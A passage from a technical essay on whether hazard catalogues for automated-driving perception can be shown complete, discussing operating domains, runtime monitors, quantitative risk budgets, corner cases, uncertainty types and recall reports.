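Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating and report that it agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other. The comparison favours the program because it mostly used defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed. For the cruise-control defeaters in this set, the kappa between the reviewers was −0.50. A program that gave every defeater the top mark would have had a kappa of 0 with each reviewer. The trained program gave the top mark to 40 of the 42 defeaters, and its kappa was −0.09 with one reviewer and 0.10 with the other.

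*LLMs as Judges* (2025) has language models review assurance cases, a broader task that it says no earlier approach had explored. Much of this research used GPT-4-generation models, and current models are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to what a model could find today. A fair test would remove several entries from a good unpublished catalogue, then have people and models search separately for reasons to doubt that it was complete. It would also be useful to compare the models with people who have a checklist of common defeaters, as Graydon and Lehman suggest. They also point out that supervising a model differs from doing the analysis oneself, and that nobody knows how well people supervise models.

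### Putting a number on confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to combine confidence in the parts of an argument. If *doubt* is 1 minus confidence, the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises that imply it:

$$1 - P(C) \;\le\; \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - P(C_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose a team is 99 percent confident that it has dealt with each of the fourteen concerns in the 2024 Bosch catalogue, and 90 percent confident that the catalogue omits nothing relevant. The doubts add up to $14 \times 1 + 10 = 24$ percent, so the team should be at least 76 percent confident that it has dealt with every relevant concern. If the premises are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidences instead, which gives about 78 percent. If much more testing raised the confidence in each of the fourteen to 99.9 percent, the total doubt would fall only to 11.4 percent,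 and 10 points of this would come from the claim of completeness. Even if the figures are rough, they suggest that more work would then help most if it went into checking for omissions.

The team cannot show where the 90 percent comes from. It could ask experts, but they would be estimating the chance of something none of them has thought of. More elaborate methods have problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or similar ways of weighing evidence, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from all twelve by changing the proposals' own examples.

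In Assurance 2.0, the decision to accept a case depends on whether people judge the argument sound and have dealt with the doubts, not on such numbers. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the numbers help balance effort across the argument and match the amount of evidence to the level of risk.

According to Goodenough and colleagues, engineers who find that a system fails in some conditions have only two options. They can fix the system, or they can change the claim, for example by saying that the device works reliably as long as nobody uses it below freezing. A team that suspects its catalogue is missing an unknown hazard cannot fix the catalogue, because the team doesn't know what to add. But it can reduce the doubt by claiming completeness for a narrower set of conditions.

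## Completeness within a defined operating domain

A team that limits its claim to the operational design domain (ODD) can use a much shorter catalogue. The team needs to list only what could make the detector fail where the car is allowed to drive itself. If a car drives itself only on motorways, its catalogue can leave out school crossings.

Safety claims normally have limits of this kind. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium that writes guidelines for the car industry, restricts its top-level claim to the intended use of a service, by the intended people, in the intended environments. For a vehicle, the ODD can define those environments.

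An exclusion also removes hazards that nobody has thought of. If the car never drives itself through a junction, no junction hazard can harm anyone while it is driving itself. This covers the old rural stop sign and any junction hazard that no analyst has listed. An exclusion removes a whole class of hazards without anyone having to identify its members, while independent lists and answered doubts deal with hazards one at a time.

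### How engineers describe a domain

SAE J3016, which defines the term ODD, also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system drives within its domain, but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without the driver's help. Level 5 has no domain limits, so a claim of completeness relative to a domain is of no use there.

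ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a vocabulary for describing operating domains, mainly for Levels 3 and 4. The vocabulary is a tree of attributes with three main branches.

| Branch | What it contains | Some of its attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed location | Road type, lane markings, signs, road surface, junctions |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, atmosphere and data connections | Rain, snow, wind, temperature, light, connectivity |
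| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users, the automated vehicle itself |

Engineers set measurable limits on the attributes. They might allow rain of less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, or a top speed of 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain.

Under the standard, a team that names a broad attribute also includes all of that attribute's predefined subattributes in its domain, even those it doesn't mention. If the team names a zone, everything inside the zone is part of the domain unless the team explicitly excludes it.

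These rules only help with attributes that somebody has defined. The taxonomy sorts signs by type, mobility, duration and language, and lets users define their quality. It has no attribute for the age of a sign's design. A team may add one, but first it has to realise that the age matters. ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the place where a system operates, so it asks for clear boundaries and fallback manoeuvres.

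Some teams derive their attributes from a hazard analysis. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from the danger that a self-parking car will hit a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They trace the causes with a fault tree and turn the conditions they find into attributes. Their table divides the car's own lighting, ambient light, rain, fog, snow and speed into 21 bands in total, which make 1,350 combinations. They then refine the limits with simulation data. For example, in one set of light, fog and sun conditions, the car is inside its domain only up to 43.79 km/h.

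This method gives engineers a reason for every attribute, but it makes the domain depend on the hazard analysis, just as the variables in Thomas's grid for train doors depended on the team's list of hazards. If the analysts overlook a hazard, they may never add the attribute that would have described it.

### The claim as a conditional

Let $D$ be the set of situations that the description allows, and let $L$ be the catalogue. The relative claim is then

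$$\text{if a situation is in } D,\ \text{every relevant cause of failure in it has an entry in } L.$$

The team still has to support this with a grid, independent lists or answered doubts, though it now has fewer situations to consider. To rely on the catalogue while the car is on the road, the team needs three further claims:

- **The description includes every property that matters to the perception component.** Otherwise two situations can have the same description although the network works in one and fails in the other.
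- **The vehicle stays inside the domain or detects that it is leaving.** The conditional gives no assurance about a car that has driven into heavy rain without noticing.
- **The domain does not change unnoticed.** A road authority might introduce a new pattern of stop sign after the team has written its catalogue.

The last of these depends partly on people outside the company. A carmaker may assume that the road authority will repaint worn lane markings, and the authority may not know that anyone relies on this. MISRA warns that such mistaken assumptions can undermine the overall claim even if every organisation has supported its own part. No single organisation is responsible for checking that the parts fit together.

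### What a team can count

Take a domain description with ten attributes, such as road type, weather, light and speed, and give each attribute four values. This makes $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, which is too many to test on the road. The number of pairs of values is much smaller:

$$\binom{10}{2}\times 4^2 = 45\times 16 = 720.$$

If an operating domain has ten attributes with four values each, there are 720 pairs of values to cover, such as heavy rain at night. Every test scene has a value for all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs. A team needs at least 16 scenes, because any two attributes have 16 pairs of values between them and each scene covers only one of those. With well-chosen scenes, 28 are enough to cover all 720 pairs. In practice, the team would have to remove impossible pairs, such as rain in a tunnel. A reviewer can then check the coverage with a short program.

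Pairs are worth the extra work because a condition may only matter in combination with another. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, illustrate this with a car that has stopped partly in the lane ahead. They generate artificial test results for the distance $y$ at which a sensor detects it, using the formula

$$y = 3 + x_1 - 2x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_2x_3 + \text{noise}.$$

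Here $x_1$ is how far the stopped car sticks out, $x_2$ is its angle and $x_3$ is the speed of the approaching car. Each is either low ($-1$) or high ($+1$). At low speed, the two terms that contain the angle cancel, so the angle seems to have no effect. At high speed, they add up to $-4x_2$, so the angle has a large effect. Changing one factor at a time from a low baseline failed to reveal this in 100 tests, while testing every combination revealed it in 96.

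Covering all the pairs doesn't cover every combination of three conditions. The ten attributes have $120 \times 64 = 7{,}680$ triples of values, and 28 scenes can include at most 3,360 of them. The team at least knows about this gap and can reduce it with more scenes.

An attribute that nobody named leaves no such trace. Suppose sign design should have been an eleventh attribute, with the four values "current", "old", "temporary" and "home-made". This would have added 160 pairs. If every sign in the 28 scenes had the current design, the tests would have covered 40 of those pairs, and no scene would have included the old rural sign. True coverage would be 760 of 880 pairs, or 86 percent, but the program would still report 720 out of 720 because it has no column for sign design.

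### Why the description stays coarse

Abrecht and colleagues argue that no team can name every property that matters, using a single intersection as an example. To plan a route through it, engineers can describe its lanes, traffic lights, signs, geometry and road users. For a camera-based network, they also have to describe the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. A still finer description would have to specify pixels, and the number of possibilities would be practically infinite. The ODD can therefore only be a coarse description in human terms, while the network processes pixels.

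They conclude that engineers, since they can't specify the details of their data, should collect it in a way that brings in details at random, for instance by recording in many real situations instead of on a test track. This partly addresses the problem of the unnamed attribute. If one stop sign in 5,000 has an old design, a random sample of 10,000 signs has about an 86 percent chance of including at least one, even if nobody on the team has thought about sign design.

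However, the network would probably not learn much from one or two pictures among 10,000, and missing them would hardly affect its average score. This is part of the second argument, that a finite amount of data can't cover a domain with practically unlimited variety. Some kinds of object will be so rare in the data that the detector handles them less well, and others will be absent. Abrecht and colleagues add that the distribution may have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very unusual events falls off so slowly that engineers can't neglect them. The researchers expect some gap between the data and the domain to remain however much data a team collects.

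Their third argument is that the domain shifts over time. Seasons change within months, sensors age over years, and fashion and technology change what appears on the street, as electric scooters did. Some of these shifts are easier to deal with than others. Winter comes every year, so a team can add snow to its description in advance or exclude it, but nobody can do that for a kind of vehicle that doesn't exist yet.

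The argument about specification is the strongest objection to the relative claim, because it already applies on the day the team signs the safety case. Some domains are still easier to describe than others. An empty motorway lane has fewer properties that could matter than a market street, even if nobody can list all of them for either.

### A motorway traffic jam

BMW's first approved Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3, has a very narrow operating domain. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away. Werling and colleagues explain the safety framework behind it using a simplified version, in which the car stays in its lane behind another vehicle on a German motorway, by day or night, including in tunnels. The car asks the driver to take over if it rains, if the jam clears, and before roadworks or an exit. If the driver doesn't respond, the car comes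 to a controlled stop in its lane.

These limits remove a large part of the catalogue. Motorways have no pedestrian crossings or stop signs, and cyclists may not use them. If the limits fix five of the earlier count's ten attributes at one value each, 1,024 combinations remain, about a thousandth of the original number. The limits also make some of the remaining hazards rarer. Because the car follows another vehicle at a safe distance, a falling tree endangers it only if it lands in the gap between them. In the paper's example, this would cause fewer than one severe injury per billion hours of driving, a rate low enough to accept without a special safety requirement.

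Even for this domain, Werling and colleagues write that "no approach known to us can claim completeness" in identifying hazards. They argue on other grounds that their hazard scenarios suffice. They describe each scenario only by what is needed to judge the consequences of bad behaviour by the car and leave the causes for later, which keeps the number of scenarios manageable. For example, rain can make the car brake too late, but in their analysis it doesn't change what happens in the resulting collision, so it isn't part of the scenario at this stage.

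They then search for scenarios from two directions, building up traffic scenes in six layers with a published model and working down from a model of what the car should do. Data from vehicles on the road help to find scenarios that both searches missed.

For each hazard, the team can accept the risk, write a safety requirement or change the product. Werling and colleagues say that changing the product usually reduces risk the most. In one example, the sensors seem unlikely to make automatic lane changes safe enough, so the team removes that feature. The entries about automatic lane changes then drop out of the analysis because the car no longer makes them.

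However, if people crash less often in the narrower domain, the system has to meet a stricter standard, because the framework requires it to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would in the same conditions. Narrowing the domain can also make the system available too rarely to be useful to customers. For this reason, when a simulation of the partly blocked lane gave too high a risk, the team in the example rejected a lower speed limit. The team instead limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

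Later, the team looks for conditions that affect the sensors. Experts propose possible factors, the ODD supplies their ranges, and experiments show which ones matter. This is a rigorous way to choose among factors, but it can test only the ones the experts proposed.

The case for the BMW system is therefore a good argument that its hazards are few and well studied, but a weaker argument that none is missing. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that developers may overlook a scenario and that their risk estimates may leave out the risks it poses. They report that field monitoring has shown the system operating within the expected norms, which is encouraging, but they do not say how far it has driven.

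### City streets

Few of these simplifications are available in a city, where the car has to deal with junctions, roundabouts, parked vehicles and streets shared with people on foot. ISO's definition of vulnerable road users includes motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians, horse riders and people with disabilities, and a city can have all of them on one street. A team could exclude junctions from a motorway system and still have a useful product, but a city car that can't handle junctions could barely travel beyond its own block.

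BMW's plans differ between the two settings. According to *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities* (Padeanu, 2026), the company will introduce a city system in 2027 that helps with turns, lane changes, intersections and roundabouts. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it (Chilton, 2026, *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*).

The catalogue has much less to achieve when a driver supervises the system. Werling and colleagues suggest that one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable at Level 2, because the driver can usually correct it, and a company can demonstrate that rate with road tests. In their Level 3 example of the partly blocked lane, they allow one failure in two million encounters.

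Cost, law and demand also affect what a company sells, so BMW's choice doesn't prove that nobody can make the relative claim for a city. Demand matters for narrow domains too. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW isn't offering its Level 3 system on the updated 7 Series because too few customers wanted it, although development continues.

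Other companies already run driverless taxis in some cities, within zones drawn on a map. Engineers can study every junction in such a zone, and they could find the old stop sign by driving down each street. But the boundary restricts only the taxi, not who or what else enters the zone, so the list of fixed objects may come close to complete while the list of moving ones stays open-ended.

### Monitoring the domain while driving

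Excluding rain from the domain helps only if the car detects the rain. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how researchers have increasingly used the ODD to monitor a system as it runs and decide when it should fall back to a safer mode, rather than treating the ODD as a fixed description.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for automated trucks that leave their operating domain on trips between freight hubs. The truck has to classify the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside the permitted range, and carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as stopping safely. Each step can fail separately. If the limit is 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, the sensor may measure 2 when the true figure is 3. The truck may also measure the rain correctly but compare it wrongly with the limit, or detect that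 it has left its domain but fail to stop.

An undetected exit can be dangerous even if the vehicle seems to drive normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that can still drive outside its domain but can no longer carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre. If a fault then occurs, the vehicle may stop safely only by luck. Sharp limits are also a problem, because if the domain ends at 90 percent humidity and the air is close to that value, the vehicle may cross the boundary repeatedly without detecting it.

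A monitor also needs to recognise each attribute, and training a separate detector for each takes a lot of work. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, which process images and text, could do this without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, including 55 road markings and 12 weather conditions. The models did best when the instructions included definitions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and divided the concepts among several expert roles.

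With such a model, engineers could add "stop sign of an old design" to the monitor by writing a definition, so an omission would be much easier to correct once someone had noticed it. The test was fairly easy because each image showed its concept clearly, most were taken in daylight, and Ünal and colleagues left out moving objects. They measured only how often a model found the right concept, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

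Other monitors don't need a named attribute. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor and test them on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An ODD monitor checks the specified operating conditions. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal states or outputs for signs that the network is likely to be wrong.

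*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. The old rural sign is inside the domain but missing from the training data. An ODD monitor would therefore not flag it, but an out-of-distribution monitor might, even though nobody had thought to list old signs.

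Such a monitor would be valuable, but it can't replace a complete description. Dario and colleagues explain that a network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, and that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they can't fully specify the domain. Monitoring the network's own behaviour is a more direct way to look for errors, but it can also miss some.

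Slow changes in the domain are hard to see from a single car, so BMW also monitors the whole fleet. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre, and the company can shut the system down in an area where unexpected incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues note that the arrival of automated cars may change how often hazardous scenarios occur. Counting manoeuvres is a good way to notice changes that make the cars stop more often. But a car that fails to recognise a new kind of object may not stop at all, and the team would then have to learn about the change from a crash report, a complaint or a recording that someone happened to check.

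## The level of description at which a list can be closed

Suppose a car misses the old rural stop sign and hits a cyclist. An accident investigator would record a collision with a vulnerable road user. The perception team could record an output insufficiency (the missed sign), a safety concern (the gap in the training images) or a triggering condition (the sign's old design). The network received only an array of pixel values. All five describe the same event, but a list that is complete at one level can have large gaps at another.

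Disagreements about completeness are therefore partly disagreements about the level of description. STPA's four categories cover every unsafe command but do not identify causes. Abrecht and colleagues were thinking of light, colour and texture when they argued that nobody can fully specify an operating domain. A safety argument needs a level at which the list is closed and a designer can work out from each entry what to build or test.

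### A budget for harmful outcomes

Warg and colleagues close the list at the highest level, that of the harm itself. They point out that driving situations are very numerous and that the ones a car meets depend on how it drives. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s². For a human driver, engineers can estimate how often someone needs to brake harder than that. An automated car that detects the fault can keep a longer distance and slow down earlier, so it may rarely need to brake harder. Engineers who list the situations before designing the car therefore risk circular reasoning.

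Their *quantitative risk norm* replaces the list of hazards with limits on how often accidents may happen. A company first divides consequences into classes, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. It can add classes for lesser harms, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian. It then defines types of incident so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type. Each type gets its own safety goal, which sets a maximum frequency for incidents of that type.

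Let $f_{j,k}$ be the frequency with which incidents of type $k$ lead to consequences of class $j$, and let $F_j$ be the budget for that class. With $n$ types of incident, the car meets the norm if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_{j,k} < F_j \quad \text{for every class } j.$$

Suppose a company allows 10 fatal incidents per billion hours of driving. If collisions with vulnerable road users contribute 3 and collisions with other vehicles contribute 5, that leaves 2 for all other fatal incidents, such as driving into a wall.

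The addition matters because a car could meet a limit for each kind of incident and still cause too much harm overall. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises an example in ISO 21448 that derives a tolerable rate for one hazardous behaviour from an acceptable rate of harm. One of its main objections is that the example doesn't add up the harm from different hazardous behaviours. If five behaviours each caused harm at the acceptable rate, the total could be five times that rate.

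Warg and colleagues illustrate the types with three kinds of encounter between the car and a vulnerable road user:

| Incident | Possible consequences |
|---|---|
| The car comes within 1 metre at more than 10 km/h, without contact | Fright, or an emergency manoeuvre |
| The car hits the person at less than 10 km/h | Light or moderate injuries |
| The car hits the person at 10 to 70 km/h | Injuries or death |

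If 70 percent of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30 percent cause moderate ones, halving slow collisions halves their contribution to both classes. The collision types also have to help designers. Warg and colleagues would not separate collisions with haemophiliacs from other collisions, because no perception system could use the distinction. They would separate side impacts from frontal ones only if the car could act on the difference. They add an ethical limit, because a budget that let all the deaths fall on children would be unacceptable even if the total were low.

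Warg and colleagues call such a classification "complete by definition". The logic is sound, but someone still has to check the definitions. Their three example types include no collisions above 70 km/h and no near misses at walking pace, though a full classification could easily add both. They acknowledge that it is harder to define incidents that the car causes among other people, such as when two drivers swerve to avoid it and hit each other. They also only surmise that engineers can treat a pile-up as the sum of several two-party collisions.

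### What the budget leaves to the designers

A goal such as "keep slow collisions with vulnerable road users below this frequency" contains nothing about low sun or old signs. Warg and colleagues admit that "much of the complexity remains" for the next stage, when engineers turn the goals into requirements for the parts of the car. They expect the engineers to analyse scenarios and failures at that stage.

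*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of the Swedish research project behind the norm, describes this as confining the analysis of situations to the solution domain. It is confined there because the relevant situations depend largely on how a company builds its system. The report also states that a proof of safety has to cover every traffic scenario possible within the intended use, including those nobody identified beforehand. The norm therefore postpones the open-ended list of situations but does not remove the need for it.

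Postponing it still helps, because the safety goal already exists under the norm, whereas a forgotten situation can leave the car without one under the older method. A crash counts against the norm's budget whatever caused it. Warg and colleagues apply one budget to software faults, broken hardware and the performance limits of sensors.

Engineers can also turn the budget into a requirement for a single encounter. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this for pedestrians by dividing the average time between encounters by the minimum allowed time between accidents. Suppose the norm allows one accident of a certain severity per 100 million hours. If the car meets a pedestrian every hour in the city, it may have such an accident in at most one in 100 million encounters. If it meets one every 10,000 hours on a motorway, the limit is one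 in 10,000 encounters. Engineers can set these limits without listing every way a pedestrian could appear, as long as they know how often pedestrians do.

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren built a larger safety argument on the norm in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (2025). They argue that a list of loss events (accidents and near-accidents) can be exhaustive because the categories don't depend on how the car works. A generic category can then hold all "other" loss events.

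Unlike a bare entry for "anything else", this category has some content because it sets a numerical limit. In the example above, "other" fatal incidents may occur at most 2 times per billion hours, and a company could discover that its cars had exceeded this. But the category gives designers nothing to work on, and before release the company would need evidence about events it had not described.

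The argument of Gyllenhammar and colleagues also has conditions. Their list is exhaustive only within the operating domain, which the company must specify and understand well enough. To show that the car meets the norm, they assume that engineers have properly considered all statistically relevant adverse events. This is another completeness claim, and no definition can make it true. They propose supporting it with crash statistics and data on how often events occur, which companies can collect independently of any particular car. They expect this evidence to give a good bound on the probability of unseen events, though they accept that "some rare events are yet to happen".

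Gyllenhammar and colleagues' design uses the norm while the car is driving. The car estimates the probability of each kind of loss and restricts its behaviour accordingly, for example by slowing down where an animal might run out. This could protect people from hazards that nobody listed, but it depends on perception software that reliably estimates its own uncertainty, which they consider an open research problem.

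### Errors in the output

One level down, a list can also be closed if the output format is fixed. A typical detector reports a set of objects, each with a class, a position and a size. An engineer checks it by pairing the reported objects with the real ones. The only errors this can reveal are a real object with no report, a report with no real object, and a pair that differs in some attribute. The engineer also has to check that the report came in time.

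These categories help the people who design the rest of the car. Warg and colleagues give the example of requiring that perception not overestimate the area ahead that is free of vulnerable road users. A single maximum frequency covers this error whatever its cause, and redundant sensors can meet that limit jointly. If two independent channels each make the error once in 10,000 cases, both make it in the same case only once in 100 million.

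That calculation fails if the same circumstance defeats both channels, as low sun might with two cameras. To find out whether the channels are independent, engineers have to study causes, and the list of output errors doesn't contain any. Without causes, the list also gives little help to the people who train the network.

### Safety concerns

The fourteen concerns in the 2024 Bosch catalogue are much more useful to a machine-learning team, because a team that reads the entry on labelling quality knows to check its labels. However, no rule generated the fourteen, so there is no proof that a fifteenth is impossible. The concerns also overlap, which Abrecht and colleagues don't regard as a problem, since one remedy can then address several concerns. But because of the overlap, a team can't give each concern a share of an accident budget and add up the shares.

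*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) takes a different approach to closing the list of causes. *Corner cases* are rare and difficult situations, which earlier researchers usually defined by example. Schmidt and colleagues object that lists of examples do not scale and depend on what people find difficult. For example, one earlier scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler drive only in traffic jams.

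They define a corner case relative to the training data instead. An input $x$ with the correct label $y$ is a corner case if

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \approx 0.$$

One classification divides corner cases into two kinds. In a *semantic* corner case, an object unfamiliar to the network appears in an otherwise familiar image. In a *co-variate* corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks unfamiliar, perhaps because of fog.

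The two categories can stay the same forever because their members change. If a team adds foggy images to the training data, fog stops being a corner case. But the categories don't cover everything. Schmidt and colleagues leave out dangers that are not visible in a single image, such as a child hidden behind a parked car. Read literally, their formulas also exclude an unknown object in fog, because the semantic definition requires a familiar image and the co-variate definition requires a familiar label. They clearly intend such a case to count as both, since they tested their method on images of road obstacles with artificial fog. The definitions are more useful for a monitor that examines each image as it arrives than for an engineer who wants to know in advance which images to collect.

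*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes another way to make the causes manageable, which is to look for factors associated with dangerous traffic situations and graph the causal links between them. The analysis collects a "finite" list of such factors within an open environment. A finite list is easier to work through, but because every finished list is finite, this doesn't show that the list has no gaps.

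### Triggering conditions and the third planet

Triggering conditions are the most useful entries for testing, because an engineer can photograph an old stop sign or drive into a low sun. They are also the hardest to list in full. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a 2020 Bosch paper by Gansch and Adee, explains the difficulty by distinguishing three kinds of uncertainty.

They imagine a universe with only two planets. An astronomer who records their positions many times can state the probability of finding a planet in a given region, but not where it will be at a given moment. This randomness within the model is *aleatory* uncertainty. The astronomer's probabilities are also slightly wrong because they rest on limited observations. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and more observations reduce it.

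Now suppose the planets start to deviate from every prediction because a third planet is pulling on them. More precise measurements of the first two would not have helped, since the model included only those two. Gansch and Adee call this *ontological* uncertainty, where a model completely leaves out some relevant aspect of the system. They admit that the boundary between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness.

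Gansch and Adee's road example is a classifier whose developers expected only cars and pedestrians. Their analysis includes a third possibility, "unknown", with a probability of 10 percent. In their illustrative figures, the classifier reports no object for 4.5 percent of cars and pedestrians and for 70 percent of unknown objects. Unknown objects then account for more than 60 percent of the objects the classifier misses.

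Engineers who add "unknown" to the model can reason about what they may have left out, but they still don't know what to photograph. Gansch and Adee recommend restricting the operating domain and keeping the design simple where possible. To handle the ontological uncertainty that remains, they trust observing cars after release more than building tolerance into the system, because designers can only build in what they know. Gansch and Adee conclude that nobody can completely disregard this uncertainty for a car in an open environment, and that the safety case should address it.

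### Every possible image

At the lowest level, the list is closed again. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, and each can take 256 values. The number of possible images is therefore

$$256^{640 \times 480} = 256^{307200} \approx 10^{739811}.$$

A camera taking 30 pictures a second for ten years would record about $10^{10}$ images, and a billion such cameras would record about $10^{19}$. Yet the list is complete and includes pictures of vehicles that nobody has invented.

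Such a list is also useless to a designer, because each entry is a string of numbers that doesn't indicate whether the image shows a pedestrian or how the network should respond. But the network works at this level, and Willers and colleagues warn that people can hardly identify in advance which situations will be rare for the network.

They suggest combining the two kinds of description. A team first specifies its data in human terms, such as weather and road type, and checks that the images contain the planned variations. It then looks for gaps in the raw data, for instance with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Sampling from the compressed descriptions may reveal kinds of image that the human description left out. This is a sensible way to search, though an autoencoder trained only on ordinary traffic may represent a new kind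 of vehicle badly.

### Electric scooters at every level

Electric scooters are a useful test because they arrived after engineers had already built many detection datasets. The table follows them down the levels.

| Level | Is a closed list possible? | Did scooters need a new entry? | What an entry tells a designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | Yes, by definition | No: collision with a vulnerable road user | How often the car may cause it |
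| Output insufficiency | Yes, for a fixed output format | No: wrong class or missed object | What the rest of the car must tolerate |
| Safety concern | Nobody has shown that it is | No: distributional shift over time | Which part of development to check |
| Triggering condition | Not in an open world | Yes: a rider standing on a moving board | What to photograph and test |
| Sensor input | Yes, by counting | No: the images were always possible | Almost nothing |

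Even where scooters fit an existing entry, they can change whether the car meets the norm. In the earlier budget, collisions with vulnerable road users contributed 3 fatal incidents per billion hours. If scooters raised this to 6, the total would rise from 8 to 11 and exceed the budget of 10. The car would then no longer meet the norm, even though the list of incident types would be as complete as before.

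The labelling rules determine which outputs count as errors. A detector with classes only for cars, bicycles and pedestrians may report a scooter rider as a pedestrian, and the planner may then predict that the rider will move at walking pace. If the rules define every upright person as a pedestrian, the output is correct under the specification but still misleading. Adding a fourth class for scooter riders raises the number of possible confusions between classes from 6 to 12, but a list that covers them all under "wrong class" doesn't grow.

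The list of safety concerns already had a relevant heading too, distributional shift over time. In 2020, Willers and colleagues illustrated it with the release of new vehicles that look different. Anyone who took the entry seriously had a reason to watch for new kinds of road user, but not to collect pictures of people on scooters in particular.

### Stable or merely vague?

The upper levels may have needed no change when scooters appeared because they capture something stable about driving, or because their headings are so vague that anything fits. To find out, a company could set its categories and the rules for applying them in advance, have people sort every road incident from the next few years, and count how often engineers have to add a category at each level. If the upper levels are stable, they should need few or no additions while the list of triggering conditions keeps growing.

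The count is not enough on its own, because a vague enough list would never need an addition. The company should also count how many of the incidents its existing tests for each category would have exposed, since a vague category would do badly on that measure. The risk norm has some protection against vagueness because its categories come with frequencies that a car can exceed. A safety concern has no such number, so its value depends on the tests and checks that a team derives from it.

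There is little published data on this. The two new concerns on the 2024 Bosch list came from engineers' feedback, not from sorting incidents on the road, so the list's slow growth is only weak evidence of stability. ISO 21448 requires companies to monitor their cars in the field for new risks, so some companies may already have the records for a proper count.

Recall reports provide a few individual cases, including one in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that a car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying right next to it. The company paused its driverless service, changed the software and recalled the earlier version, which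 had been on 270 vehicles.

The scooter did not matter here, since a fallen cyclist could have been in the same danger. The output error was ordinary, in that the software stopped detecting a person, but the triggering condition was extremely specific. If the robotaxi was still moving at walking pace, its near miss fits none of the three illustrative outcome types from Warg and colleagues, who count a near miss only above 10 km/h. A complete classification would cover it, but a company that had copied the illustration would have needed to add a new category or an "other" one.

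Two more cases show how hard the sorting can be. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. The outcome fits an existing type, but the perception software may have misjudged the cyclist's position, or the planner may have overreacted to correct perception data. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* describes a robotaxi that made a wide right turn in August 2025 and crossed partly into the opposing lane. Perception may have had nothing to do with that incident.

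Three cases from one company can't establish a rate at any level. In the scooter report, under "description of the cause", Zoox states that the car may not detect a person lying next to it at low speed. This repeats the output error and the triggering condition without explaining why the software failed. The reason could be a lack of training images of people on the ground, a blind spot close to the car, or a rule in the tracking software. Outsiders can't count such incidents properly until companies publish causes in that detail, because they can't tell whether an incident fits one of the fourteen concerns or requires a fifteenth.

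## What can be said about hazards nobody has listed

A team that can't show that its catalogue is complete can instead admit that entries are missing and try to estimate how much harm the missing ones could do. It then has to justify the probability it assigns to that harm, rather than the completeness of its list.

Nuclear engineers have also argued about unlisted hazards. In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants by listing ways they could happen. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, paraphrase a critic who objected that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so however careful the analysts were, he would still worry about the scenarios they hadn't thought of.

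### An entry for everything else

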